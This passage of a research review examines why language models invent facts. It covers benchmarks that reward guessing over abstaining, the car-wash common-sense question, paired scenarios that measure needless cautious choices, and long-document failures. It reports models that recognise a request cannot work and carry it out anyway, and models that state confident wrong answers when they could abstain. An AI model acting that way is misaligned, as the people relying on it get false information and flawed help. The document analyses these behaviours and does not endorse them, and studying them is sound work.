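The model uses familiarity with a name as a shortcut for deciding whether to answer. This works most of the time, because a model that recognises a name usually knows something about the person or thing named, but it fails when the model doesn't know the particular fact requested. This completes the hypothesis about balance by explaining why the model answers at all. Something else, perhaps a common association, determines which wrong answer it gives. Both studies examined models from 2024, and neither measured what share of invented facts comes from this mechanism.

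### Tests that reward guessing

A model that always declined to answer when unsure would invent few facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that developers end up with models that guess instead, because most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

Say that a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A guess that is right with probability $p$ has an expected score of

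$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero only if $p > L/(1+L)$. When wrong answers cost nothing, every guess is worth making, even one with a 1 in 365 chance. When they cost 3 points, a guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain unless it is more than 75% sure.

The strength of the incentive to guess depends on the test. A model that knows 600 of 1,000 birthdays and guesses the rest gains about one correct answer and adds 399 false ones. If each question has four options, the same strategy gains about 100 correct answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

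Ranking models by accuracy can favour the less reliable one, as Kalai and colleagues showed by running two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini therefore scored higher on accuracy despite making nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt stated that there was no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini did with the same prompt. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra answers were right, so abstaining had mostly been sensible.

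Scoring can explain why a finished model offers its guess as an answer, but the other explanations are needed to account for why it lacks a fact or prefers one wrong answer to another. The evidence that scoring has this effect is indirect. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare how often they invent facts.

### How often do leading models invent facts?

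In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA. They also tried a simple check, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table gives approximate percentages calculated from the average scores they published.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
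| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Gemini 3 Pro gave the fewest wrong answers because it answered the most questions correctly. But when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of abstaining about 97% of the time, compared with about 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. Which model hallucinates less therefore depends on whether one measures wrong answers as a share of all questions or only of those the model did not answer correctly.

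These rates are much higher than users would see with everyday questions, because SimpleQA consists of questions chosen because GPT-4 had trouble with them. Newer models have since replaced all four.

The check cut wrong answers by about two thirds in three of the models and by a third in Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy in all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

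The remaining wrong answers are harder to explain as guesses. On 9–20% of the questions, a model gave a wrong answer twice and rated the two answers as consistent. Two random guesses at a birthday would match only once in 365 times. Guesses will match more often on questions with few plausible answers, but many of these errors probably come from a steady tendency to give one particular wrong answer. A common association or a memorised falsehood could produce that tendency.

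## Why do models contradict the text in front of them, or common sense?

A model may get a question wrong because it never learned the relevant fact, but that can't explain errors when the prompt contains the answer or the question needs only common sense. These errors are a way to test the other half of the hypothesis about balance, that a model recalls something familiar when it should read or reason.

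Researchers often create such conflicts on purpose. NQ-Swap pairs questions with passages in which a different answer has replaced the original, so a model that uses the passage will answer differently from one that relies on memory. MemoTrap contains requests for well-known proverbs with new endings. If a user asks for a version of "actions speak louder than words" that ends in "silence" and the model still writes "words", it has recited the proverb instead of following the request.

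### Accepting familiar conclusions

Natural language inference allows a more controlled test, because the answer should depend on whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, not on whether it is true. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and separately whether a premise entailed it. In one version, they replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one. For example, if "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" becomes "George Bush resided in Texas", the premise no longer entails that he is a politician from Texas.

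The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to accept these false entailments when they had judged the hypothesis to be true. About 10% of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis, which adds some noise. Telling the models to ignore what they knew made little difference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85 on the unaltered problems when familiarity pointed to the right answer and 11 when it pointed to the wrong one.

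The researchers also changed the names in the sentences without changing the logic. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds if India is replaced with Helsinki and rice with Granny Smith apples. GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of true entailments with the original names, 67% with rare names and 55% with common ones. A model that relied only on the meaning of "exports tons of" would have done equally well with any names, so some of GPT-3.5's original successes probably came from remembering the conclusion.

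The models also relied on how common the words were. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and specific statements often entail general ones, as "sprint" entails "run". McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "location X", which left the models almost nothing to recall. The models were then 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false entailment if the premise's wording was rarer than the hypothesis's. This effect was weaker with the real names.

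The word-frequency rule is a shortcut. Accepting a familiar conclusion combines memorisation with a shortcut, since the model uses a remembered fact as evidence for a logical relation. However, a model may have inferred, rather than memorised, a statement that it judges true. LLaMA and PaLM were only pretrained, so later training cannot have caused the effect in those two. All three models are old by 2026 standards.

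### Copying and recalling inside the network

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, examined how language models process a prompt that contradicts a memorised fact. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where copying from the prompt gives "Google" and recalling the fact gives "Apple". Across 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) favoured the copied word 96% of the time and Pythia-6.9B about 70% of the time.

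The researchers then traced which parts of the network raised or lowered each word's score. A transformer's attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In GPT-2, several heads in the later layers used the "Google" in the prompt to raise that word's score. Two other heads accounted for about 70% of the opposing effect. Both also drew on "Google", but they lowered its score and did little to raise the score of "Apple". So when the model recalled "Apple" instead of copying "Google", the main cause was the suppression of "Google".

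When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the weight that these two heads gave to the copied word by five, the model gave the recalled answer in 50% of cases instead of 4%, which confirmed that the heads matter. Changing three heads in Pythia raised the rate from 30% to 50%. Recall was also more common when the two answers were similar in meaning. It was more common in larger models too, as one would expect if a larger store of facts competes more strongly with the context.

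Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found a flaw in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that each model had memorised, but GPT-2 ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. On the others, it may have memorised the fact only weakly, so the 96% probably overstates how often copying overrides a memorised answer.

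The main findings held after Dotsinski and colleagues corrected the data, but attention heads in the newer Llama 3.1 8B were far less specialised. Support for the copied word also fell markedly when the prompt ended with a question ("What company developed iPhone?") instead of repeating the sentence word for word, which people rarely do when they ask a model about a document. Some of what looked like reading in the original test may therefore have been repetition.

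### Training that weakens reliance on the context

Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that a model's reliance on the context can rise and then fall during instruction tuning, the supervised stage of fine-tuning, even though this training should make the model better at using the text in a request. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) attributes the fall to training examples whose answers the model already knows. Suppose an example asks for the capital of France and includes a passage that names Paris. The model can answer by reading the passage or by recalling the fact, and training can strengthen the recall. The network that learned to tell stars from moons by their location had the same problem, because nothing in its training data favoured the intended rule.

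Another possible cause is that instruction data gives models little practice at using the text in a prompt. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that context-dependent requests were rare in all three datasets it examined. Training on passages that contradict a model's stored knowledge can make the model rely more on the context, and so can context-aware decoding, which amplifies the context's influence as the model writes.

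A model may also answer from training items that only resemble the question. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *KSHSeek*, trained small models with 124 million to 1.1 billion parameters on science questions, each with a passage containing the answer. When they then added data on finance, trivia and basketball, the models' answers moved away from the correct ones more often than towards them. In one case, a model wrote "adrenal and pancreatic gland" instead of the correct answer, "accessory organs". The word "gland" was not in the prompt but appeared in trivia items that resembled the question.

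Wang and colleagues removed about 0.5% of each added dataset, choosing the items that overlapped most with the other datasets. They report that this reduced such errors by 6.5% in the largest GPT-2 model they fine-tuned but did little for the smallest. The evidence that the errors came from similar items is weak. "Gland" is a likely word in any wrong answer about organs, so finding it in a similar item does not show that the model took it from there. They also compared the reduced data only with the full data, not with data from which the same number of random items had been removed.

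### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a common-sense question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, and that in a later test of 53 models, only five answered correctly in repeated trials.

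Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain such errors as a competition between paths. Each path runs from a cue in the prompt, $k$, to a task, $t$, and then to an answer, $y$. The cue "50 metres" leads to the task of choosing how to travel a short distance, and so to "walk". The cue "car wash" leads to the task of working out what the errand needs, and so to "drive". For a prompt $z$, the model's answer is a weighted mixture:

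$$P(y \mid z) = \sum_{k,t} P(k,t \mid z)\,P(y \mid z;k,t)$$

Their theorem compares the chance of the shortcut answer with that of the correct one. Approximately,

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})} \gtrsim \frac{f_{\text{shortcut}}}{f_{\text{correct}}} \cdot \frac{r_{\text{shortcut}}}{r_{\text{correct}}}$$

Here $f$ is how often a path's cue and task occurred together in training, and $r$ is the probability that the path gives its own answer when the model follows it. If the distance path was nine times as common as the car-wash path, and both always give their own answers, the model will output "walk" about 90% of the time.

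Hu and colleagues get this result by assuming that the prompt does not shift the choice between the two cues, which is very close to what they set out to explain. A model that cannot use the prompt to tell which cue matters will fall back on the more common one, and the paper defines the shortcut as the more common path. The theorem shows what follows from choosing by frequency, but it gives no independent reason to think that models choose this way.

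Hu and colleagues say the assumption fits cues that rarely appeared together in training. If a model has often seen two cues together, it may have learned which one matters. The researchers also give a looser version in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each path by up to a factor $B$. The shortcut is then sure to dominate only if it was more than $B^2$ times as common in training, or more than nine times if $B$ is 3. This version is more plausible, but using it to predict an error requires knowing $B$ and the training frequencies, and the researchers measured neither.

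### Did the models know the facts?

Hu and colleagues built a test called TrapQA to see whether models fail even when they know the relevant facts. It includes 2,925 questions that describe a person in a way that fits two similar scientists, then add a fact that rules one of them out. One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had.

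The table gives the results in per cent. For DeepSeek, "low" and "high" are its non-reasoning and reasoning modes.

| Model | Thinking | Error rate | Error rate when both facts known | Share of errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | low | 37.23 | 34.46 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | high | 10.56 | 6.04 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.90 | 18.99 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.22 | 2.62 | 36 |
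| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.76 | 7.91 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.26 | 6.25 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.50 | 2.01 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.15 | 2.59 | 80 |

In every setting, the models had answered both fact checks correctly for a large share of the questions they got wrong. Random guessing explains very few of these passes. The checks were yes-or-no, so guessing at random would produce two wrong answers as often as two right ones, but DeepSeek's non-reasoning mode got both wrong on only 51 questions and both right on 1,741. Educated guesses could explain more of the passes. Most of the remaining errors involved one missing fact, so a lack of knowledge also contributed.

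The models made these errors because they struggled to recall facts about two people and compare them at the same time. When the researchers added profiles of both scientists to the prompt, six of the eight settings produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.38%. The clause that ruled out one scientist was the same with or without the profiles, so the models could follow it, and the errors do not show that they disregarded the text in front of them.

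The results also provide little evidence that training frequency causes the errors. If a common name were the shortcut, models should make mistakes more often when the wrong scientist is more famous than the right one. In all eight settings, they made mistakes less often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little thinking got 17% of those questions wrong, compared with 34% of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a link between a scientist and a particular attribute, such as an award. They may be right, but they did not measure how common such links are in the training data.

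TrapQA also has 500 everyday questions, which are closer to the car-wash problem. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the model must choose whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 36.4%. These questions have no separate fact checks, but all four models very likely know that a mechanic needs the tractor to inspect it. Comparisons between companies are unreliable because Gemini helped write the scientist questions and GPT helped write the everyday ones.

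### How much does the hidden condition count?

Li and colleagues measured what happens to a model's preference as the distance changes. They gave seven open models questions about going to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The score

$$s(d) = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive})$$

is positive when the model prefers walking a distance $d$. For a model that had worked out that the car must be there, distance would make no difference to the car-wash answer. But in all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both errands:

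$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The shift $\delta$ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, so the car-wash errand reduced the odds of "walk" by a factor of between roughly 7 and 24,000. Six models still favoured "walk" at short distances and switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer at every distance, but only because its initial bias towards "walk" was small. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was 0.9, so a shift of −2.5 made it negative.

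The prompt therefore changes the balance between the cues, often by a lot. This counts against the strict assumption in Hu and colleagues' theorem but is compatible with their looser version. On another set of questions, Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as they weakened the misleading cue, which also suggests that the cue contributes to the error.

By the definitions used so far, the car-wash error is a shortcut, not memorisation. "Walk if it is near" is a general rule that works for most errands, and a model can apply it without having stored any particular example. The error also doesn't fit neatly into either half of the hypothesis about balance, because the model extends a pattern too far, but avoiding the error required reasoning, not remembering a fact.

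### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can also say "drive" without considering the car, simply because it favours the more cautious option. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, makes an item light enough to carry. The hidden condition applies in one version and not in the other, so the right choice should change too. They call the difference between the two rates selectivity:

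$$S = P(\text{cautious option} \mid \text{condition applies}) - P(\text{cautious option} \mid \text{condition removed})$$

The "cautious option" is the one the hidden condition requires, such as driving. A model that always chose it would get every question right when the condition applied, but its selectivity would be 0. The table shows how often six of the ten models, in their July 2026 versions, chose it.

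| | Condition applies (should be high) | Condition removed (should be low) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors when the condition applied, but it ranked fourth in selectivity because it often applied conditions that had been removed. GPT-5.4 had a selectivity of 0.61. All ten models applied a removed condition more often than they missed a real one. Some of their apparent common sense is therefore another shortcut, a habit of choosing the cautious option. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to select the scenarios.

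Conditions like the one in the car-wash question, where an object has to be at the destination, were still the hardest. The ten models chose correctly 73% of the time on these, compared with 92–100% for other kinds of condition. GPT-5.4 scored 47% on them.

The paired scenarios can reveal memorised answers, as can altered riddles, which models often answer as if they were the familiar version. The car-wash question is now famous enough to be in training data, so memorisation can hide a failure to reason as well as cause one. A model that has memorised "drive" as the answer will look sensible until somebody asks about going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

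### Noticing the problem and complying anyway

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each request also included irrelevant numbers that invited calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 45.5% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 8.8%. Models did worse on requests with more numbers. The researchers chose to keep requests that made a model fail, so the rates do not show how often models make such errors in ordinary use. Newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026.

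The models sometimes pointed out the problem and then carried out the request anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 13.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 21.7% and GLM-5.1 in 44.0%. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked again, either stating the problem outright or asking about it without the surrounding task. Over 90% of the new answers were correct. They conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but that the task's framing suppresses it.

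This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The check covered only responses that mentioned the problem, so the models plainly had the knowledge in those cases. It left out the responses that never mentioned it, which made up 31% of the total for Claude Opus 4.7 and 32% for GPT-5.5, and some of those may come from ignorance. When a model names the problem and complies anyway, a trained habit of doing what users ask seems a more natural explanation than memorisation or a misleading pattern.

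### Does reasoning before answering help?

More thinking greatly reduced errors on the scientist questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. It helped GPT-5.2 only a little, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse. A model that writes out what it knows about both scientists before choosing is in nearly the same position as one given their profiles in the prompt, and errors almost disappeared when the profiles were given. Claude's results fit this explanation, since its errors on questions where it knew both facts fell from 424 to 66, while its other errors fell less, from 275 to 116. Hu and colleagues did not compare levels of thinking on the everyday questions.

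The instructions in the prompt can greatly change how often a model answers the car-wash question correctly. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the question with six prompts, running 20 trials of each. The model never answered correctly when given the question alone. It answered correctly in 85% of trials when it had to set out the situation and the task before answering, but in only 30% when the prompt instead gave details about the user's car and where it was parked.

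That improvement mostly disappeared when the instruction was part of a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which the same instruction worked 100 times out of 100 on its own. Inside two versions of the longer prompt, which was of the kind companies use in products, it worked 0 times and 6 times out of 20. In the better of the two, seven responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of them recommended driving. The other four correct recommendations did not mention the reason.

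A single question with a fixed answer cannot show whether an instruction improves reasoning or just makes "drive" more likely. Li and colleagues tested several instructions on their paired scenarios with four models. Asking for step-by-step thinking changed selectivity by at most about 0.01. Of 12 comparisons involving three instructions, only one showed a reliable gain, of 0.04. When they asked GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first, it did no better where a condition applied, and it chose the cautious option unnecessarily 5 percentage points more often. Some of the models may already reason by default, which would leave less room for a prompt to help.

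Wu and colleagues got much larger gains by telling two models to first check whether a task was feasible. But every request in their test is impossible, so a model could score well by rejecting everything with a reason that sounded right, even if it had not become better at telling possible tasks from impossible ones.

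## Do failures on long documents have the same cause?

Language models often miss or misuse information in a long document that they would handle correctly in a short passage. Under the balance hypothesis, a model may look for relevant text by matching words from the question, a shortcut that fails when the passage is worded differently. It may also answer from stored knowledge of a familiar document instead of reading it. The main rival explanation is that length itself causes the failures, because of how attention works, how the network encodes positions, and how few long texts were in its training data.

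These explanations predict different errors. If models match words, they should do worse when the question and the passage have no words in common, and worse still when an irrelevant passage contains the question's words. If they rely on stored knowledge, they should do better on famous books than on new ones. If length is the problem, accuracy should fall as the input grows, even when the text is unfamiliar and nothing in it is misleading.

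### Matching words instead of meaning

In the standard test of long-document reading, researchers hide one sentence (the "needle") in a long stretch of unrelated text (the "haystack") and ask about it. The question usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the needle without understanding it. In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed this overlap. One needle says that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks who has been to Saxony, the German state that includes Dresden, so the answer takes two steps.

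The researchers hid the needles at many different depths in random excerpts from books. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 97.3% to 42.7%. Both models answered almost every question correctly in short texts, so they had the necessary knowledge.

Models did much better when the question shared words with the needle. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered 98.5% of direct questions, such as who lives next to the Semper Opera House, but only 25.9% of the two-step ones. But a model that could only match words would fail the Dresden question at any length. These models could use meaning to find the needle, though less reliably as the text grew.

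Modarressi and colleagues attribute the fall to the attention mechanism, and a simplified calculation shows how length could have this effect. An attention head divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens it can see. If the relevant token scores $s$ points higher than each of $n$ irrelevant ones, its share is

$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n}$$

Suppose a link in meaning gives the relevant token an advantage of 8 in its attention score, while a shared word gives it 12. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens, the relevant token receives 75% of the attention through the link in meaning and 99% through the shared word. With 32,000, its share drops to 9% for the link in meaning but only to 84% for the shared word. On this account, a longer text weakens every clue and the weaker clues fail first, so word matching and length are not separate causes.

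The researchers also added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword, and accuracy fell further. We would expect this if models used a shortcut, and it is the best evidence in *NoLiMa* that they do. However, any reader that uses words as one clue among several would also lose some accuracy, so the result does not show that models rely on words instead of meaning.

### Novels the model may already know

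Models can answer many questions about famous novels without reading them. When *NovelQA* (2024) removed the novels from the prompt, GPT-4 still answered 60.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly and Claude 2.1 answered 51.8%. Lucky guesses and hints in the answer options probably explain part of this, because the scores fell to 34.3% and 22.4% when the models had to write their own answers. Still, a good score on a classic is weak evidence that a model has read the text in the prompt. For this reason, *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which asks models to judge claims about whole novels, reports its results both with and without four classics that were probably in the training data.

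In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to eliminate the advantage models get from remembering a book. They generated 11,584 questions about 103 novels and discarded every question that any of four leading models of 2025 could answer without the book. This filter and other checks left 1,124 questions. On these, no model scored above 11.7% without the book, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6% and GPT-4.1 72.1% with the full text.

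Models therefore still make many errors when they cannot recall the right answer. But the filter removed only questions that a model answered correctly from memory, so a model could still get some of the remaining questions wrong by trusting a false memory of the book. Comparing its wrong answers with the ones it gives without the book would help show how often this happens.

Another approach is to plant false information in the text, as researchers have done with short passages. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters and includes needles that contradict world knowledge. Models must also cite the sentences that support their answers, which helps to distinguish failing to find the evidence from failing to use it. The paper attributes the failures mainly to not finding the evidence.

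In *SagaScale*, accuracy was 6.3 points lower across all the novels than across those of up to 128,000 tokens. Input length may not be the cause, because the gap was 6.8 points when the models were given only three short excerpts chosen by a search tool, which made the input equally short for every book. Longer novels may have harder questions, or the right passage may be harder to find in them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, unlike the other models that could take in a million tokens, was about equally accurate at all lengths.

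In *SagaScale*, when the input was long, OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often ignored a simple instruction on formatting the answer, a failure that clearly has nothing to do with knowing the book.

### Position in the text

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues showed that models made less use of information in the middle of a long input than of information at the beginning or end. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested whether this also holds for reasoning problems. They placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of the input and filled the rest with similar problems, which had worked solutions in one version and none in another.

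The table shows accuracy in per cent for three pairs of older and newer models from the same companies. Each figure comes from 50 problems, so small differences mean little.

| Model | 64K, with solutions: end | 64K, with solutions: middle | 8K, no solutions: end | 8K, no solutions: middle | 8K, no solutions: middle, plus a copy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 | 98 | 22 | 98 |
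| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 98 | 94 | 80 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 | 96 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98 | 92 | 94 | 40 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 | 98 |

When the other problems came with solutions, position barely affected the DeepSeek and Kimi models, while MiMo-v2-Flash nearly always failed in the middle. Without solutions, all six models did worse in the middle, even with 8,000 tokens.

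Among the five older models in the study, 76% of the errors in the middle position matched the answer to one of the other problems, compared with 22% of the errors at the end. This suggests that the models had often answered the wrong question. Those wrong answers came from the surrounding text, so they reflect neither recall of training data nor a familiar pattern extended too far.

Zhang and colleagues consider the results consistent with a positional explanation, because a copy of the problem at the end restored accuracy. But the copy also makes it clearer which problem to solve. When they repeated the problem in the middle, with no copy at the end, Kimi k2.5's accuracy rose from 40% to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash's from 22% to 70%. The problem was no closer to the end than before, so part of the original failure probably came from the models failing to identify which of many similar problems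 was the target.

### The same task in a longer input

The cleanest way to test the effect of length is to keep the task the same and add text that cannot mislead. Chroma, a company that sells a search database, tested 18 models in *Context Rot*, including leading ones of 2025. It found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks such as copying a series of repeated words. Chroma has an interest in this result because its product helps developers keep inputs short.

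Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, ran a more controlled test. They split short problems into the information needed and the question, and put filler between them. Separately, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word, to check whether it could find the information. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

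They then made the filler less and less distracting:

- **Blank space.** They replaced the essays they had used as filler with spaces. With 30,000 of these, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell by 48 points.
- **Blank space before everything.** They put the spaces in front of the whole problem, so that the information came right before the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral 7B.
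- **Masked filler.** They blocked attention to the filler completely, so the model could attend only to the information and the question. The only difference from the short problem was the distance between them. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score on the addition task fell by 50 points and Mistral's by 34.

The masked version rules out most other explanations. The model cannot match words in the filler or confuse the problem with another one, and the filler receives none of its attention. Stored knowledge neither helps nor hinders adding three arbitrary numbers.

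The remaining possible cause is the way the network represents position. Attention does not account for the order of tokens by itself, so designers have to add information about position. In the most common method, rotary position encoding, the network rotates each token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, which makes attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Training texts contain far fewer pairs of distant tokens than pairs of nearby ones. A text of $L$ tokens contains $L - d$ pairs that are $d$ tokens apart, so a text of 8,192 tokens has 8,191 pairs of neighbours, only 192 pairs at a distance of 8,000, and none at 30,000. Du, Tian and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes poor performance on long inputs to this kind of imbalance.

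Changing the position encoding also reduces errors on NoLiMa, where word matching had seemed to be the problem. The method in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 28.5% to 46.1%, and three earlier methods that adjust positions raised it to 29.5–33.1%. But at 32,000 tokens the best score was only 29.1%, so either these methods correct the positions imperfectly or something else also causes errors.

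A sudden drop in accuracy near the longest input a model can take also suggests that length itself causes failures. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that GLM 4.6 answered 93.3% of questions about a set of documents correctly at 32,000 tokens and 85.8% at 128,000, but only 37.7% at 200,000. At that length, it invented answers to nearly three quarters of the questions about things that did not exist. The 11 models tested at all three lengths lost an average of 23.9 points between the shortest and the longest. It is hard to see why a model would suddenly rely more on memory or on a shortcut at 200,000 tokens.

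The balance hypothesis therefore explains only some long-document errors. Relying on matching words makes certain questions harder, and stored knowledge inflates scores on famous books, though there is little evidence on how often such knowledge causes wrong answers. Neither explains why performance generally declines with length. The hypothesis concerns models that recall something when they should apply a rule, or the reverse. It does not cover a model that cannot add three numbers across a masked gap, even if failing at unfamiliar distances could be described as generalising too little.

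There is also a simple remedy that doesn't change what the model has learned. Du, Tian and colleagues had Mistral 7B copy out the relevant information, then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only that copy. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored with no filler. The remedy only works if the model can find the relevant information.

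The effect was much smaller in the commercial models of the time. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the mathematics problems and none on the addition task, while Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on the mathematics problems.

### What leading models still get wrong

Many developers now report results on MRCR, a harder needle test. The input is a long conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for pieces of writing, and eight of the requests are almost identical. The model has to reproduce the response to one of these eight, such as the third of eight poems on the same subject. The table shows OpenAI's results for its own models, in per cent. The results for the two newest models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the others come from an earlier OpenAI announcement, as quoted by CodingFleet, a software vendor.

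| Model | 4K–8K | 128K–256K | 256K–512K | 512K–1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3 | 79.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 100.0 | 96.3 |

GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so this failure almost disappeared from OpenAI's best model in about six months. This suggests that the decline in performance on longer documents was not a fixed limit of the technology. Cheaper models still do worse. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Luna, a budget model that otherwise comes close to Sol, scored 41.3% on MRCR, compared with Sol's 91.5%.

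Scores for other companies' models are harder to interpret. The blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 76% at a million tokens, while CodingFleet lists its successor, Opus 4.7, at 32.2% for 512,000 to a million tokens. The newer model may be worse at this task, but different test conditions could also explain the gap.

A high MRCR score does not show that a model would do well on NoLiMa. In MRCR, the wording of the question identifies the eight candidates, and the hard part is choosing among them. Few developers seem to report NoLiMa results for very long documents. In June 2026, LLM Stats' public ranking *NoLiMa 64K* listed only one model, MiniCPM-SALA, which scored 42.9%. So it is unclear whether the best models of 2026 still depend on words shared by the question and the document.

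Combining information from across a long input is still harder for models than finding one item in it. The GraphWalks test gives a model a long list of links between points in a network. According to the website Agentpedia, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens when it had to find every point that links directly to a given one. When it had to follow links over several steps, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million.

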